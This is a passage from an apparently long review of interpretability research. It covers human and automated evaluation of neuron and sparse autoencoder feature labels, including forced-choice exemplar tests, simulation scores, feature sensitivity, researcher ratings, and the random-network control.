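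Exemplars closed 84% of the gap between chance (50%) and perfect accuracy (100%) on the extreme images, but less than a fifth of the gap between 60% and 100% on the covered images.

Simple rules that ignore the exemplars came close to people's accuracy on the covered images. Three of the researchers marked which copy left more of the main object visible, and always choosing that copy was correct 63% of the time, averaged across the three. Choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer region was also correct 63% of the time. With the three researchers' majority verdict, the main-object rule reached 70%, higher than the participants who had studied exemplars, even though about a third of the questions had no clear verdict and were answered by guessing.

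A participant could therefore match the others by assuming that every unit responds to the most prominent thing in the picture. This makes an accuracy of 67% weak evidence that anyone understood the unit. Participants may not have used this rule, though, and those with exemplars did better than those without.

The exemplars probably don't contain enough information to answer most of the questions. Carelessness seems a less likely explanation, because the two researchers who designed the task also took it and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers.

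### Agreement on the covered images

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants made the same choices. Kappa between participants was never above 0.40. The correct image was equally likely to be on either side, so chance agreement was about 50%. At that level, a kappa of 0.40 means two people agreed about 70% of the time.

A kappa of 0.40 is low for a task with a right answer, but higher than participants' accuracy alone would produce. Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on about 56% of questions, for a kappa of about 0.12. The pairs who reached 0.40 must have found the same questions easy or made the same mistakes, and probably both.

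Participants may have made the same mistakes because they kept visible whatever caught their eye, whether or not the unit responded to it. The researchers compared participants' choices with those of several simple rules. The rule that agreed with participants best used a program that predicts where people look in a picture, and chose the copy that covered the less eye-catching region.

For most units, people's accuracy was only a little above chance, and the average of 67% partly reflects a few easy units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. On another, they scored clearly below 50%, so they systematically preserved the wrong part of the image.

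### Recognising a family without knowing the cause

People can do well on the extreme images and poorly on the covered ones because the two tasks require different knowledge. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its exemplars will mostly show birds, so they will also contain beaks, claws, leaves and blue sky.

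If a unit responds to wings but a participant thinks it responds to beaks, she will still choose a photograph of a bird over one of a lorry every time. But if she sees two copies of the same bird photograph, one with the beak covered and one with the wing covered, she will choose the wrong one. Both copies resemble the exemplars, so she has to know which feature of birds causes the activation. The same problem arises with the unit that fires for cartons but gets the label "cat".

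The project page for the first experiment, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020), explains that participants only have to judge which of the middle images is more similar to those on the right. This is a fair test of whether exemplars share something visible, but a label is usually a stronger claim.

Researchers had hoped that synthetic images would help identify what activates a unit. A photograph of a bird often includes sky, but a program that adjusts pixels to raise the unit's activation should add sky only if the unit responds to it. The experiment with covered images found no sign of this advantage.

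The methods of the time may be partly at fault. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, show that the standard method puts far more fine detail into its images than natural photographs have, which makes the images unreadable for large modern networks. Their method avoids this by fixing how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. *VITAL* (2025) presents another method and tests it with 58 people. The method did best in a simple test in which people chose between options. But *VITAL* acknowledges that showing people reference images encourages them to look for a visual match, so a better score on such a test may not reflect any knowledge of what causes the unit to activate.

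The result for the group with blurred exemplars is harder to explain, because these people could see which region of each exemplar mattered most and still did no better than the others. Perhaps the blurring made the pictures hard to read. The sharp region, which was as large as the square, may also have contained several things that could have activated the unit, such as an eye, a beak and some feathers. In that case, even a labeller who looks at highlighted images, like the workers who labelled units for MILAN, may not know what the unit responds to.

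People may also have known more than the task could measure. A fixed square can't cover exactly the part of an image that matters, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. These limitations could explain why nobody came close to 100%, but not why exemplars raised accuracy by only 6 or 7 points.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

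Inception V1 dates from the early years of modern image networks and has a reputation for being easy to interpret, so results from it might not hold for other networks. Larger networks might do better, since they have more units and could use a separate one for each feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with nine networks. The largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, Inception V1, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

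More than 1,900 online workers took part. For each network, the researchers chose 84 units at random and collected 30 judgements of each. The workers again saw nine images from each end of the unit's range and chose between two extreme photographs. With photographs as exemplars, average accuracy was about 80% for every network. Two of the newest designs did worse than Inception V1, but most differences between networks were not significant. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so smaller ones could easily have gone undetected.

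Individual units differed much more than networks did in how easy they were to predict. A unit that was easy to predict from photographs was not always easy to predict from synthetic images. The correlation between the two was 0.37 for Inception V1 and 0.11 for a network called ResNet-50. A unit's score on this test therefore depends on the kind of images used to illustrate it.

The most important finding for labelling is that accuracy dropped sharply when people chose between less extreme images. The researchers kept the exemplars the same but replaced the most extreme photographs in the choice with ones at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, along with equally moderate ones from the low end. The drop appeared in both networks they tested, even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic images, accuracy fell almost to 50%.

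The 99th percentile is still a very high activation. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 activate the unit above this level. A label that predicts the top hundred images well may therefore be of little use for the rest of those 10,000.

How much accuracy dropped for a unit had little to do with how well people had done on its extreme images. Researchers therefore can't find the units with reliable labels just by picking those with the highest accuracy on extreme images.

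The task might have been unfair if the moderate images belonged to a separate group that the exemplars don't represent. To check, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel plotted the distribution of activations for 15 units. Each had one smooth hump, with no separate peaks at high activations. They conclude that the moderate images should show the same kind of behaviour as the extreme ones.

This argument isn't fully convincing, because a unit with two facets can have a smooth distribution if the activations for the two overlap. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dog faces and a little less strongly to cupcakes. The top of the range will be all dogs, and cupcakes will become more common further down, but the distribution may not show the change. In that case, the low accuracy would correctly indicate that the exemplars had left something out.

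Some of the drop would occur even if people understood the unit perfectly. The two images are closer in activation, so small details that no short description would mention are more likely to determine which one activates the unit more. Paulo and Belrose found something similar with sparse autoencoder features. When the intruder came from a nearby activation decile, a language model's accuracy was close to chance.

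### A program that compares images

If people solve the task with extreme images by judging resemblance, a program that measures only resemblance should also be able to solve it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an early version of such a program, which picks whichever of the two images is closer to the unit's top nine. One reason for building it was to save money, since the human study of nine networks had cost about $12,000.

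Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a score. Write E⁺ for the exemplars from the high end, E⁻ for those from the low end and s(q, E) for the average similarity between an image q and a set E. The program first calculates how much more an image resembles the high end than the low end:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

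It does this for the correct choice, q⁺, and for the wrong one, q⁻. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is then

p = σ(c × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c is a constant that the researchers set using a small part of the human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of images. The similarities come from DreamSim, a program trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

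Suppose the correct choice has a similarity of 0.60 to the high-end exemplars and 0.30 to the low-end ones, and the wrong choice has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.30 for the correct choice and −0.10 for the wrong one, a difference of 0.40. If c were 6, p would be about 0.92. If the two images resembled the exemplars equally, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Once the images have been chosen, the program uses no information about the network's internals or what causes the activations. Its scores still correlated with people's at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across networks. Only 30 people had judged each unit, so chance variation in the human scores would have limited even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82 across units.

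The researchers then tested the program on units that nobody had judged yet. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The program predicted that people would be about 99% accurate on the high-scoring units and about 60% accurate on the low-scoring ones. When 236 people took the test, their accuracy was close to these predictions.

This is good evidence that resemblance is enough to explain which units people find easy. It doesn't prove that people answer the way the program does, because two judges can find the same units easy but make different mistakes. But it shows that high accuracy on this task requires no insight into the unit beyond what similar-looking pictures provide.

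The program also made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. Inception V1 scored highest, and networks that were better at classifying images tended to score lower. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) uses similarity programs in the same way to run a version of the intruder test on neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

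These programs are useful for finding units whose exemplars have no visible theme. A high score is less informative, since the feather unit would score high whether it was labeled "feathers", "beaks" or "birds".

### How confident people were

Participants in the laboratory experiments, the test with covered images and the study of nine networks all rated their confidence on the same scale from 1 to 3. In the laboratory, people who answered correctly were very confident much more often after seeing photographs than after seeing synthetic images. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs raised accuracy as well, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

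It is harder to say how often people were very confident and wrong, because neither Borowski and colleagues nor Zimmermann and colleagues state the percentages, though both plot the ratings separately for right and wrong answers. In the first laboratory experiment, ten people made 450 choices with photographs and got about 36 wrong, so very confident mistakes were at most about 8% of their answers. With the covered images, about a third of the answers were wrong, so very confident mistakes could have been far more common.

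The study of nine networks provides the clearest evidence on whether people's confidence predicted their accuracy. With photographs, very confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones for almost every network. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two of the seven networks tested. People were less confident with synthetic images overall, so they seem to have noticed that the task was harder, but they couldn't tell which of their answers were more likely to be wrong.

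This result is fairly encouraging for ordinary exemplar lists, which consist of real inputs. But participants saw the right answer after every choice, so they could learn how often they were wrong and adjust their ratings. Labellers usually don't have that chance.

When the original task was repeated online with synthetic images, workers were right only 65% of the time, compared with 82% in the laboratory, yet they seemed more confident than the laboratory participants. This may be a sign of overconfidence, but the comparison is rough because the two groups judged different selections of units and the online workers may have needed less certainty to choose a 3.

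None of these studies can show whether exemplars raise confidence more than accuracy, because they measure accuracy as a percentage and confidence with ratings that stand for verbal descriptions. The ratings also can't be used to draw a proper calibration curve, which needs stated probabilities.

Suppose answers rated 3 ("very confident") were right 85% of the time. Someone who meant 99% sure by that rating would be overconfident, and someone who meant 75% sure would be underconfident, even though their ratings and accuracy were the same.

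Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their participants' answers, each with its confidence rating. For photographs and extreme images, about 22,700 answers across the nine networks passed the checks, and roughly 4,500 of those were wrong. That is enough to calculate how accurate people were at each rating and to see whether very confident mistakes were concentrated on particular units. But neither these answers nor more of them would show what probability each person had in mind.

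Participants also rated their confidence in a choice between two images, not in a label. Someone who is wrongly certain that the feather unit responds to beaks can still count as accurate and well calibrated on the extreme images.

No later study appears to have measured calibration for both labels and predictions. A simple study could ask participants to write a label, say how likely it is to be right, and then give a probability between 50% and 100% for each choice. The choices would need to include moderately activating and partly covered images as well as extreme ones. If true accuracy were around 80%, about 64 answers at a given level of stated confidence would be enough to measure it to within ten percentage points.

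Forced choices would also keep such an experiment short. People took about four to nine seconds per choice with the covered images. In the 25-minute sessions in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by contrast, each person gave 320 ratings, covering 16 regions in each of ten images for each of two features.

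## Testing written labels against the unit's behaviour

Participants in the forced-choice experiments could pick the right image by resemblance, without putting a pattern into words. A written label, however, must let someone who hasn't seen the exemplars predict the unit's activations on new inputs. Labels written by people have done fairly well on this test, but mostly on inputs that resemble the exemplars.

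### Scoring a label

The usual measure is the simulation score, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). A language model called the simulator reads a label and a piece of text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. If s stands for the predictions and a for the real activations, the score is the correlation between them:

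ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

A bar marks an average, and the sums run over all tokens in the test. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. The squared score is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions account for, so a score of 0.5 means they account for only 25%.

Suppose a unit responds only to application deadlines. In a dataset of 1,000 text snippets, 20 activate it, and the five with the highest activations all happen to be about university applications. Three labellers who read those five might write three different labels. To keep the arithmetic simple when testing the labels, we count the unit as either active or silent.

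| Label | Snippets that fit the label | Of those, snippets that activate the unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 100 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Deadlines for applications | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Deadlines for university applications | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |

All three labels fit every top example. "Deadlines" also fits all 20 snippets that activate the unit, so adding more top examples would not reveal that the label is too broad. But the unit does not activate on 80 of the 100 snippets that mention a deadline.

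Recall, in this setting, is the share of the unit's active inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. "Deadlines" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. "Deadlines for university applications" has the opposite problem, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. The correlation penalises both mistakes. For "deadlines", it is

ρ = (20 × 900 − 80 × 0) / √(100 × 900 × 20 × 980) ≈ 0.43

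On the top line, 20 snippets fit the label and activate the unit, 900 do neither, 80 fit the label without activating the unit, and none activate the unit without fitting the label. The numbers under the square root are the totals of snippets that fit the label, don't fit it, activate the unit and don't activate it.

The score also depends heavily on which inputs are in the test. Researchers usually mix top examples with random inputs, because most units are active so rarely that a random sample would contain hardly any activity to predict. If the test consisted of the 20 active snippets and 20 random ones, perhaps two of the random ones would mention another deadline. The correlation for "deadlines" would then be about 0.90 instead of 0.43, for the same label and unit. A score from a mixed test therefore can't be compared with one from a whole dataset, and the mixed test is a weak check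 on labels that are too broad.

### Labels written by people

The earliest scores were low. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the labels averaged 0.151, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in activations. Labels that human contractors wrote for some neurons also scored poorly in absolute terms. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

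A later comparison, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), found much higher scores. It used 100 randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. Four experts first wrote labels for a few neurons each. The expert whose labels scored consistently higher, one of the researchers, then labelled all 100.

This annotator saw the same kind of exemplar list as the machine labeller, a version of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had trained for the job. The annotator could also test a label on the simulator, see its score and revise it. The annotator wrote three labels per neuron on average, while the machine wrote 25. For both, the researchers chose the label that scored best on one set of texts and then scored it again on new ones.

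| Simulator | Human labels | Machine labels | Neurons where the machine's label scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to simulate | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, given only instructions | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 |

A score of 0.55 is good evidence that a person can learn something real about a neuron from its top examples, since labels based on imagined themes wouldn't help predict activations on new text. But few labellers are the best of four or get feedback from a simulator, so a typical labeller would probably score lower. Choi and colleagues also scored labels mostly on top examples, with 20 highly activating texts for every five random ones, and they acknowledge that such scores don't represent the neuron's full behaviour.

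The machine's lead is less impressive because it had about eight times as many attempts. The simulator in the top row had also trained on labels from a similar machine, and may have learned to make better use of their style. With the other simulator, the lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04. A gap of this size can come from wording alone. For one neuron, the machine's label was "technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with a few examples, and it scored 0.83. The human label, which most readers would say means the same thing, named the same subject with a longer list of examples and scored 0.74.

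The 21 participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) had no simulator to practise on. They worked with two sparse autoencoder features from an image network, one for branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers chose both from among the most strongly activating features, so these two may have been easier to label than most.

The images were photographs of birds, each divided into 16 squares. For each feature, participants saw five top images with the activation marked on every square as low, medium or high, and wrote down what the feature seemed to respond to. They then predicted the activation level of every square in ten more images, five of them highly activating and five random. Google's Gemma did both tasks using written captions of the squares instead of the pictures.

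Five people were excluded for missing or very vague labels. For the remaining 16, predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. The exclusions could matter quite a lot, because the human averages would have been 0.39 and 0.48 if those five had been included with scores of zero.

Most of the 16 participants correctly named branches and water, but their prediction scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for branches and 0.31 for water. Some of this variation may come from differences between labels that a count of matching labels would miss. One participant thought the water feature responded to the colour of the water, and another thought it responded to texture and waves, with bigger waves activating it more strongly. A coder would probably file both labels under "water", but they lead to different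 predictions for a calm blue lake.

Six of the 20 test images didn't activate the feature at all. The correlation is undefined when the real activations don't vary, so the researchers analysed these images separately. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised that all or nearly all of them produced no activation. These seven had written more detailed labels than the others, which suggests that vague labels led people to expect activation where there was none. Gemma got four of the six right.

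This study used only two features, so it can't show how well people label features in general. Participants also made predictions from their own labels, after seeing the exemplars, so they could draw on details they had noticed but not written down. Someone who received only the label might have done worse. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* treats describing a feature and predicting where it fires in a new image as separate abilities, and measures both.

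### Beyond the top images

In the common test, raters judge whether a label fits the unit's top images. This measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed existing tests and classed several well-known methods for image networks as measures of recall or something close to it. The label "deadlines" would get a perfect score on all of them.

Measuring precision as well requires looking for the label's concept in images that don't activate the unit. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, estimates the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept over a whole dataset. Paying workers to check all 50,000 images for a single label would cost about $600, so the researchers needed a cheaper method.

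They showed workers only 180 images per label, and chose mostly informative ones. An image is informative if the unit's activation is far from its average and the concept's presence is too. Write ā and c̄ for these two distances. The best probability of choosing image x is then

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

Nobody knows c̄ until the workers have looked at the images, so SigLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a phrase, provides an estimate. The sampling also leaves every image some chance of being picked, in case SigLIP is wrong. The calculation then gives each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen, so that the deliberate choice of images doesn't bias the result.

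Workers' mistakes are a bigger problem. *Beyond Top Activations* puts their error rate at about 23%. Suppose a label is exactly right for a unit that responds to 1% of images. A worker with this error rate who checked every image would report the concept in about 23.5% of them, and the correlation between her answers and the unit's activity would be only 0.13, making a perfect label look almost worthless.

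The study therefore had three workers check each image and combined their answers with Bayes's rule. If an image starts with a 5% chance of containing the concept, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same amount. A majority vote would treat three yeses the same as two yeses and a no, but under Bayes's rule the first raises the probability to 66% and the second only to 15%.

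The researchers tested labels for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Programs produced all the labels, five for each neuron, so the results aren't direct evidence about human labellers. The best program's labels reached a correlation of only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. That figure relies on SigLIP's guesses as the starting probabilities in Bayes's rule. With the same 5% starting probability for every image, the best program averaged about 0.11.

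The best program was the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations, not just the highest. Two newer programs that use large language models to study highly activating images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their labels were too specific. A labeller who sees five university deadlines and writes "university" makes the same kind of mistake. People who read only top examples have the same limited evidence, though they might handle it more cautiously.

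Several neurons in one of the networks had labels that scored higher, with correlations above 0.5. One of these neurons seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibexes.

Machine labels for language models had already failed a similar test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated each of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs about the concept and on no others. Its measure, F1, combines precision and recall with the same formula as BERTScore, so "deadlines" would score 0.33 despite perfect recall. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons played little or no causal role in how the model handled the concepts. Choi and colleagues cite this result as evidence that machine labels often have low precision, meaning they are too broad.

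Huang and colleagues tested labels from models that are now old. A newer model might avoid some of the errors, but it still couldn't get information from the list of top examples that the list doesn't contain.

### Features that stay silent on matching text

A feature can fail to activate on many inputs that fit its label, even when the label has a high score. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated the feature and asked for ten new snippets of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

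The researchers left labels out of the final instructions to GPT-4.1-mini. In early trials, they had included machine-written labels alongside the example snippets, but this made the model's new snippets less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general, so GPT-4.1-mini wrote text that fitted the label but not the feature. The finding is preliminary, but it is a direct example of a label making predictions worse.

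In Tian and colleagues' analysis, 1,347 features had labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how well a language model could use the label to predict where the feature was active. Most of these features were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new snippets, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

Ten snippets per feature is a small sample. A feature that responds to 70% of matching text would activate on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be better than they seem. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23, since such a feature would activate on two or fewer only about once in 600 tests.

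The new snippets might have been poor imitations. To check, the researchers rated 102 snippets for similarity to a feature's real examples, without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the 62 snippets that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 genuine snippets. Only one of the failed snippets seemed unrelated. The raters were members of the research team and the genuine sample was small, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing.

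A person can't tell from the exemplars which of the new snippets will fail to activate the feature. This matters if somebody wants to use the feature as a detector, because a feature labelled "harmful requests" may be active only on harmful requests and still miss half of them.

The 6% figure covers only the features that Tian and colleagues kept after filtering. They dropped features that were too rare or that often stopped responding when their examples were cut down to short snippets. This removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders, which had about a million features. The remaining features are probably simpler than average, and the removed ones could be more or less sensitive.

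Larger autoencoders also had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Part of the reason may be feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. *C²R* gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short" because another feature already responds to that word. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many features active at once, so leaving the general feature off can reduce the penalty.

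The accurate label would then be something like "words that start with S, except short and small". A labeller can't infer this from a list of top examples, because the list never includes the exceptions. "Starts with S" is wrong, but it may be the best label anyone could write from that evidence.

### Whose mistake is a low score?

A prediction can fail for reasons other than the labeller's mistake, such as absorption. The unit may also be too complicated for any short label, or the predictor may have misused a good one, which is why Paulo and Belrose used no labels in their intruder test.

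A label's score depends partly on which model makes the predictions. When Choi and colleagues switched simulators, the average score of the human labels fell from 0.55 to 0.34, although the labels and neurons stayed the same. That drop is several times larger than the gap between the scores of human and machine labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, average scores for one set of features rose from 0.20 to 0.35 with a larger version of Gemma, though here Gemma wrote the labels as well as making the predictions. The researchers conclude that they can't attribute a low score to the features alone, because captioning, labelling and prediction can each introduce errors.

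Shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images brought the average score down to about zero. The scores therefore reflect real information about the images, even if they understate how good some labels are. A high score has limits too, since labels for features from untrained networks can also score well.

Short labels also appear to be part of the problem. *Beyond Top Activations* reports an automated test of labels that combine several weighted concepts, with SigLIP used in place of the workers. In one network, using between four and five concepts on average instead of one raised the best program's correlation from 0.24 to 0.38. In the other, labels averaging fewer than two concepts raised it from 0.30 to 0.35. One neuron in the first network responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well.

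Even a correlation of 0.38 means that length accounts for only about 14% of the variation. It may also be that these neurons have no description that people would find natural, that the programs missed a good description, or that SigLIP failed to recognise the concepts in the images.

Choi and colleagues found that neurons with low-scoring human labels tended to have low-scoring machine labels too. These neurons may be hard to describe, but a misleading list or a weak simulator could also produce this pattern, because both labellers had read the same kind of list and their scores depended on the same simulator.

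Scoring labels that are known to be correct would show how much the predictor's own errors lower the scores. Bills and colleagues created puzzles with known answers, which Choi and colleagues used as examples when instructing their labeller. If the predictor's average score for the correct answers to such puzzles were only 0.7, a score of 0.55 for a real neuron's label would look much better.

To find out how much the labeller is at fault, researchers can keep the unit and the predictor the same and change only the label. Choi and colleagues give a striking example of a neuron whose top examples include a legal notice in capital letters, a Russian sentence about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The machine labeller proposed five labels:

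| Proposed label, slightly shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or doubts about quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The neuron has a short, accurate label that the simulator could use, so the four low scores can't be blamed on a complicated unit or a poor simulator. "Official documents" reasonably summarises some of the texts, and a second reader might well have agreed with it. But it is useless for predicting the neuron's activity, because the neuron responds to a few letters that happen to appear in those texts.

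## Researchers' ratings of sparse autoencoder features, and the untrained-network control

A low simulation score may come from a problem with the label, the unit or the predictor, so some researchers prefer to have a person judge the unit directly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. They used human judgement to test whether sparse autoencoder features make more sense to people than neurons do.

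### One rater and a 14-point scale

Their network was tiny, with one layer and 512 neurons, and their main autoencoder had 4,096 features. They left out 460 features that were never or almost never active. One team member, Adam Jermyn, then rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which.

For each unit, he formed an interpretation from the text that activated it and the tokens it makes the network more likely to predict next. A feature for DNA sequences, for example, activates on strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and promotes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". He then gave points for each of the following.

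| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the activating tokens | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the promoted tokens | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a perfect score for the promoted tokens leaves nothing for the next item to apply to.

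Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had paid too much attention to top examples. This time they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum activation, into 11 evenly spaced levels. Jermyn scored samples from different levels separately against the same overall interpretation of the unit. He scored 412 levels from 162 units, or about 2.5 per unit.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A zero meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the neuron. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Leaving out the inactive features helped the autoencoder a little, but they made up only 11% of the total, too few to explain the gap.

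The zeros also suggest that Jermyn wasn't quick to see themes. In the BERT experiment, annotators reported a pattern in a third of the sets of random sentences, whereas he found no interpretation for at least half the neurons. His task was harder, though, because his interpretation had to cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

Blinding matters here because the team had invented the method they were testing and presumably hoped that features would be rated higher than neurons. The blinding may have been imperfect, because neurons were active on nearly half of all tokens in random text and features on about an eighth. An experienced rater could perhaps have recognised a neuron from how often it was active.

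The confidence item is a weakness because it adds up to three points for being sure, whether or not the interpretation is right. A confident rater will therefore score a unit higher than a cautious rater with the same interpretation. We can't tell from Jermyn's ratings whether his confidence was justified, because he made no predictions and only judged how well each interpretation fitted the tokens he had used to form it.

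In the team's automated test, Anthropic's Claude wrote labels from examples at all levels of activation, then used them to predict activations on new text. Claude's predictions were also significantly better for features than for neurons. So the main result doesn't depend on one person's taste, although with only one human rater there is no way to tell how closely a second person's scores would have matched his.

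### Ratings from several people

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, recruited more raters to test whether features from the "gated" autoencoder they had designed were as easy to interpret as those from the standard kind. A gated autoencoder determines whether a feature is active separately from estimating how active it is.

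Five people rated 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Google's Gemma-7B. The features came in random order, and raters didn't know which autoencoder had produced each one. They wrote an explanation of each feature if they could, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable.

If these answers count as 2, 1 and 0, the gated features scored an average of 0.13 higher than the standard ones (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated features are at least comparable to standard ones, which seems right.

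Each feature had only one rater, so the study can't measure agreement on individual features. There was some evidence that raters used different standards, at least for Gemma (p = 0.03), and the researchers acknowledge that the judgements have a significant subjective component. Differences in standards have little effect on the comparison, because everyone rated both kinds of feature and a lenient rater would have raised both scores. They matter more for estimating what share of features is interpretable.

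The raters had instructions to look for an explanation of the highest activations in particular. A follow-up study in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) instead used examples from the whole range of activations. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, giving 405 ratings, and rated all three types of autoencoder similarly.

Neither study mixed in neurons or meaningless units. The raters could compare one autoencoder with another, but their answers don't show how often they would have said yes to a feature that reflected nothing in the network.

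*Jumping Ahead* did include a random baseline in its automated test, which used simulation scores. The baseline was an autoencoder with random weights, applied to the trained language model. Its labels scored much lower, but their average correlation was still clearly above zero. The simulator made its predictions on the same texts that the labels came from, which may have raised the correlation.

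### Features from a network that has learned nothing

In a different control, researchers train the autoencoder as usual, but on a language model with random weights. If an autoencoder's features reflect what a network has learned, they should make much less sense when the network has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, revised in January 2026, is now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns each token into an embedding and passes it through many layers. The researchers trained autoencoders on five versions of each model.

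| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance |
| Before training | Random | Random, but fixed for each token | Similar to trained |
| Randomised completely | Random, at the trained model's scale | Random, but fixed for each token | Similar to trained |
| Randomised except for embeddings | Random, at the trained model's scale | Learned | Similar to trained |
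| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears | Far lower |

The scores were automated. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label from the feature's top examples. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activated the feature. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

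Heap and colleagues present these scores as graphs and don't state averages for the trained and random versions. In the graphs, the random versions score much closer to the trained one than to the noise control, across model sizes and layers. A second test, in which the judge decided whether whole passages activated the feature, gave similar results. For two models, the researchers also trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and the pattern didn't change.

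The label score also did not reflect poor reconstruction by the autoencoders. For the billion-parameter model, the researchers trained some very small autoencoders that were clearly worse at reconstructing the model's activations than the full-sized ones, but their features' labels scored about as well.

### Where the features come from

Many features in random models respond to a single token. One, from the fourth layer of the largest model before any training, activates on the word "papers" in all three of its published examples: abrasive papers, a student's papers and a driver's papers. Another responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

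A random network can produce such features because it always starts from the same numbers for the same token. Let z be a long list that records which few properties are present in the input, such as the current token, with zeros everywhere else. If D is the table that turns these properties into an embedding x, then

x = Dz + noise

A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

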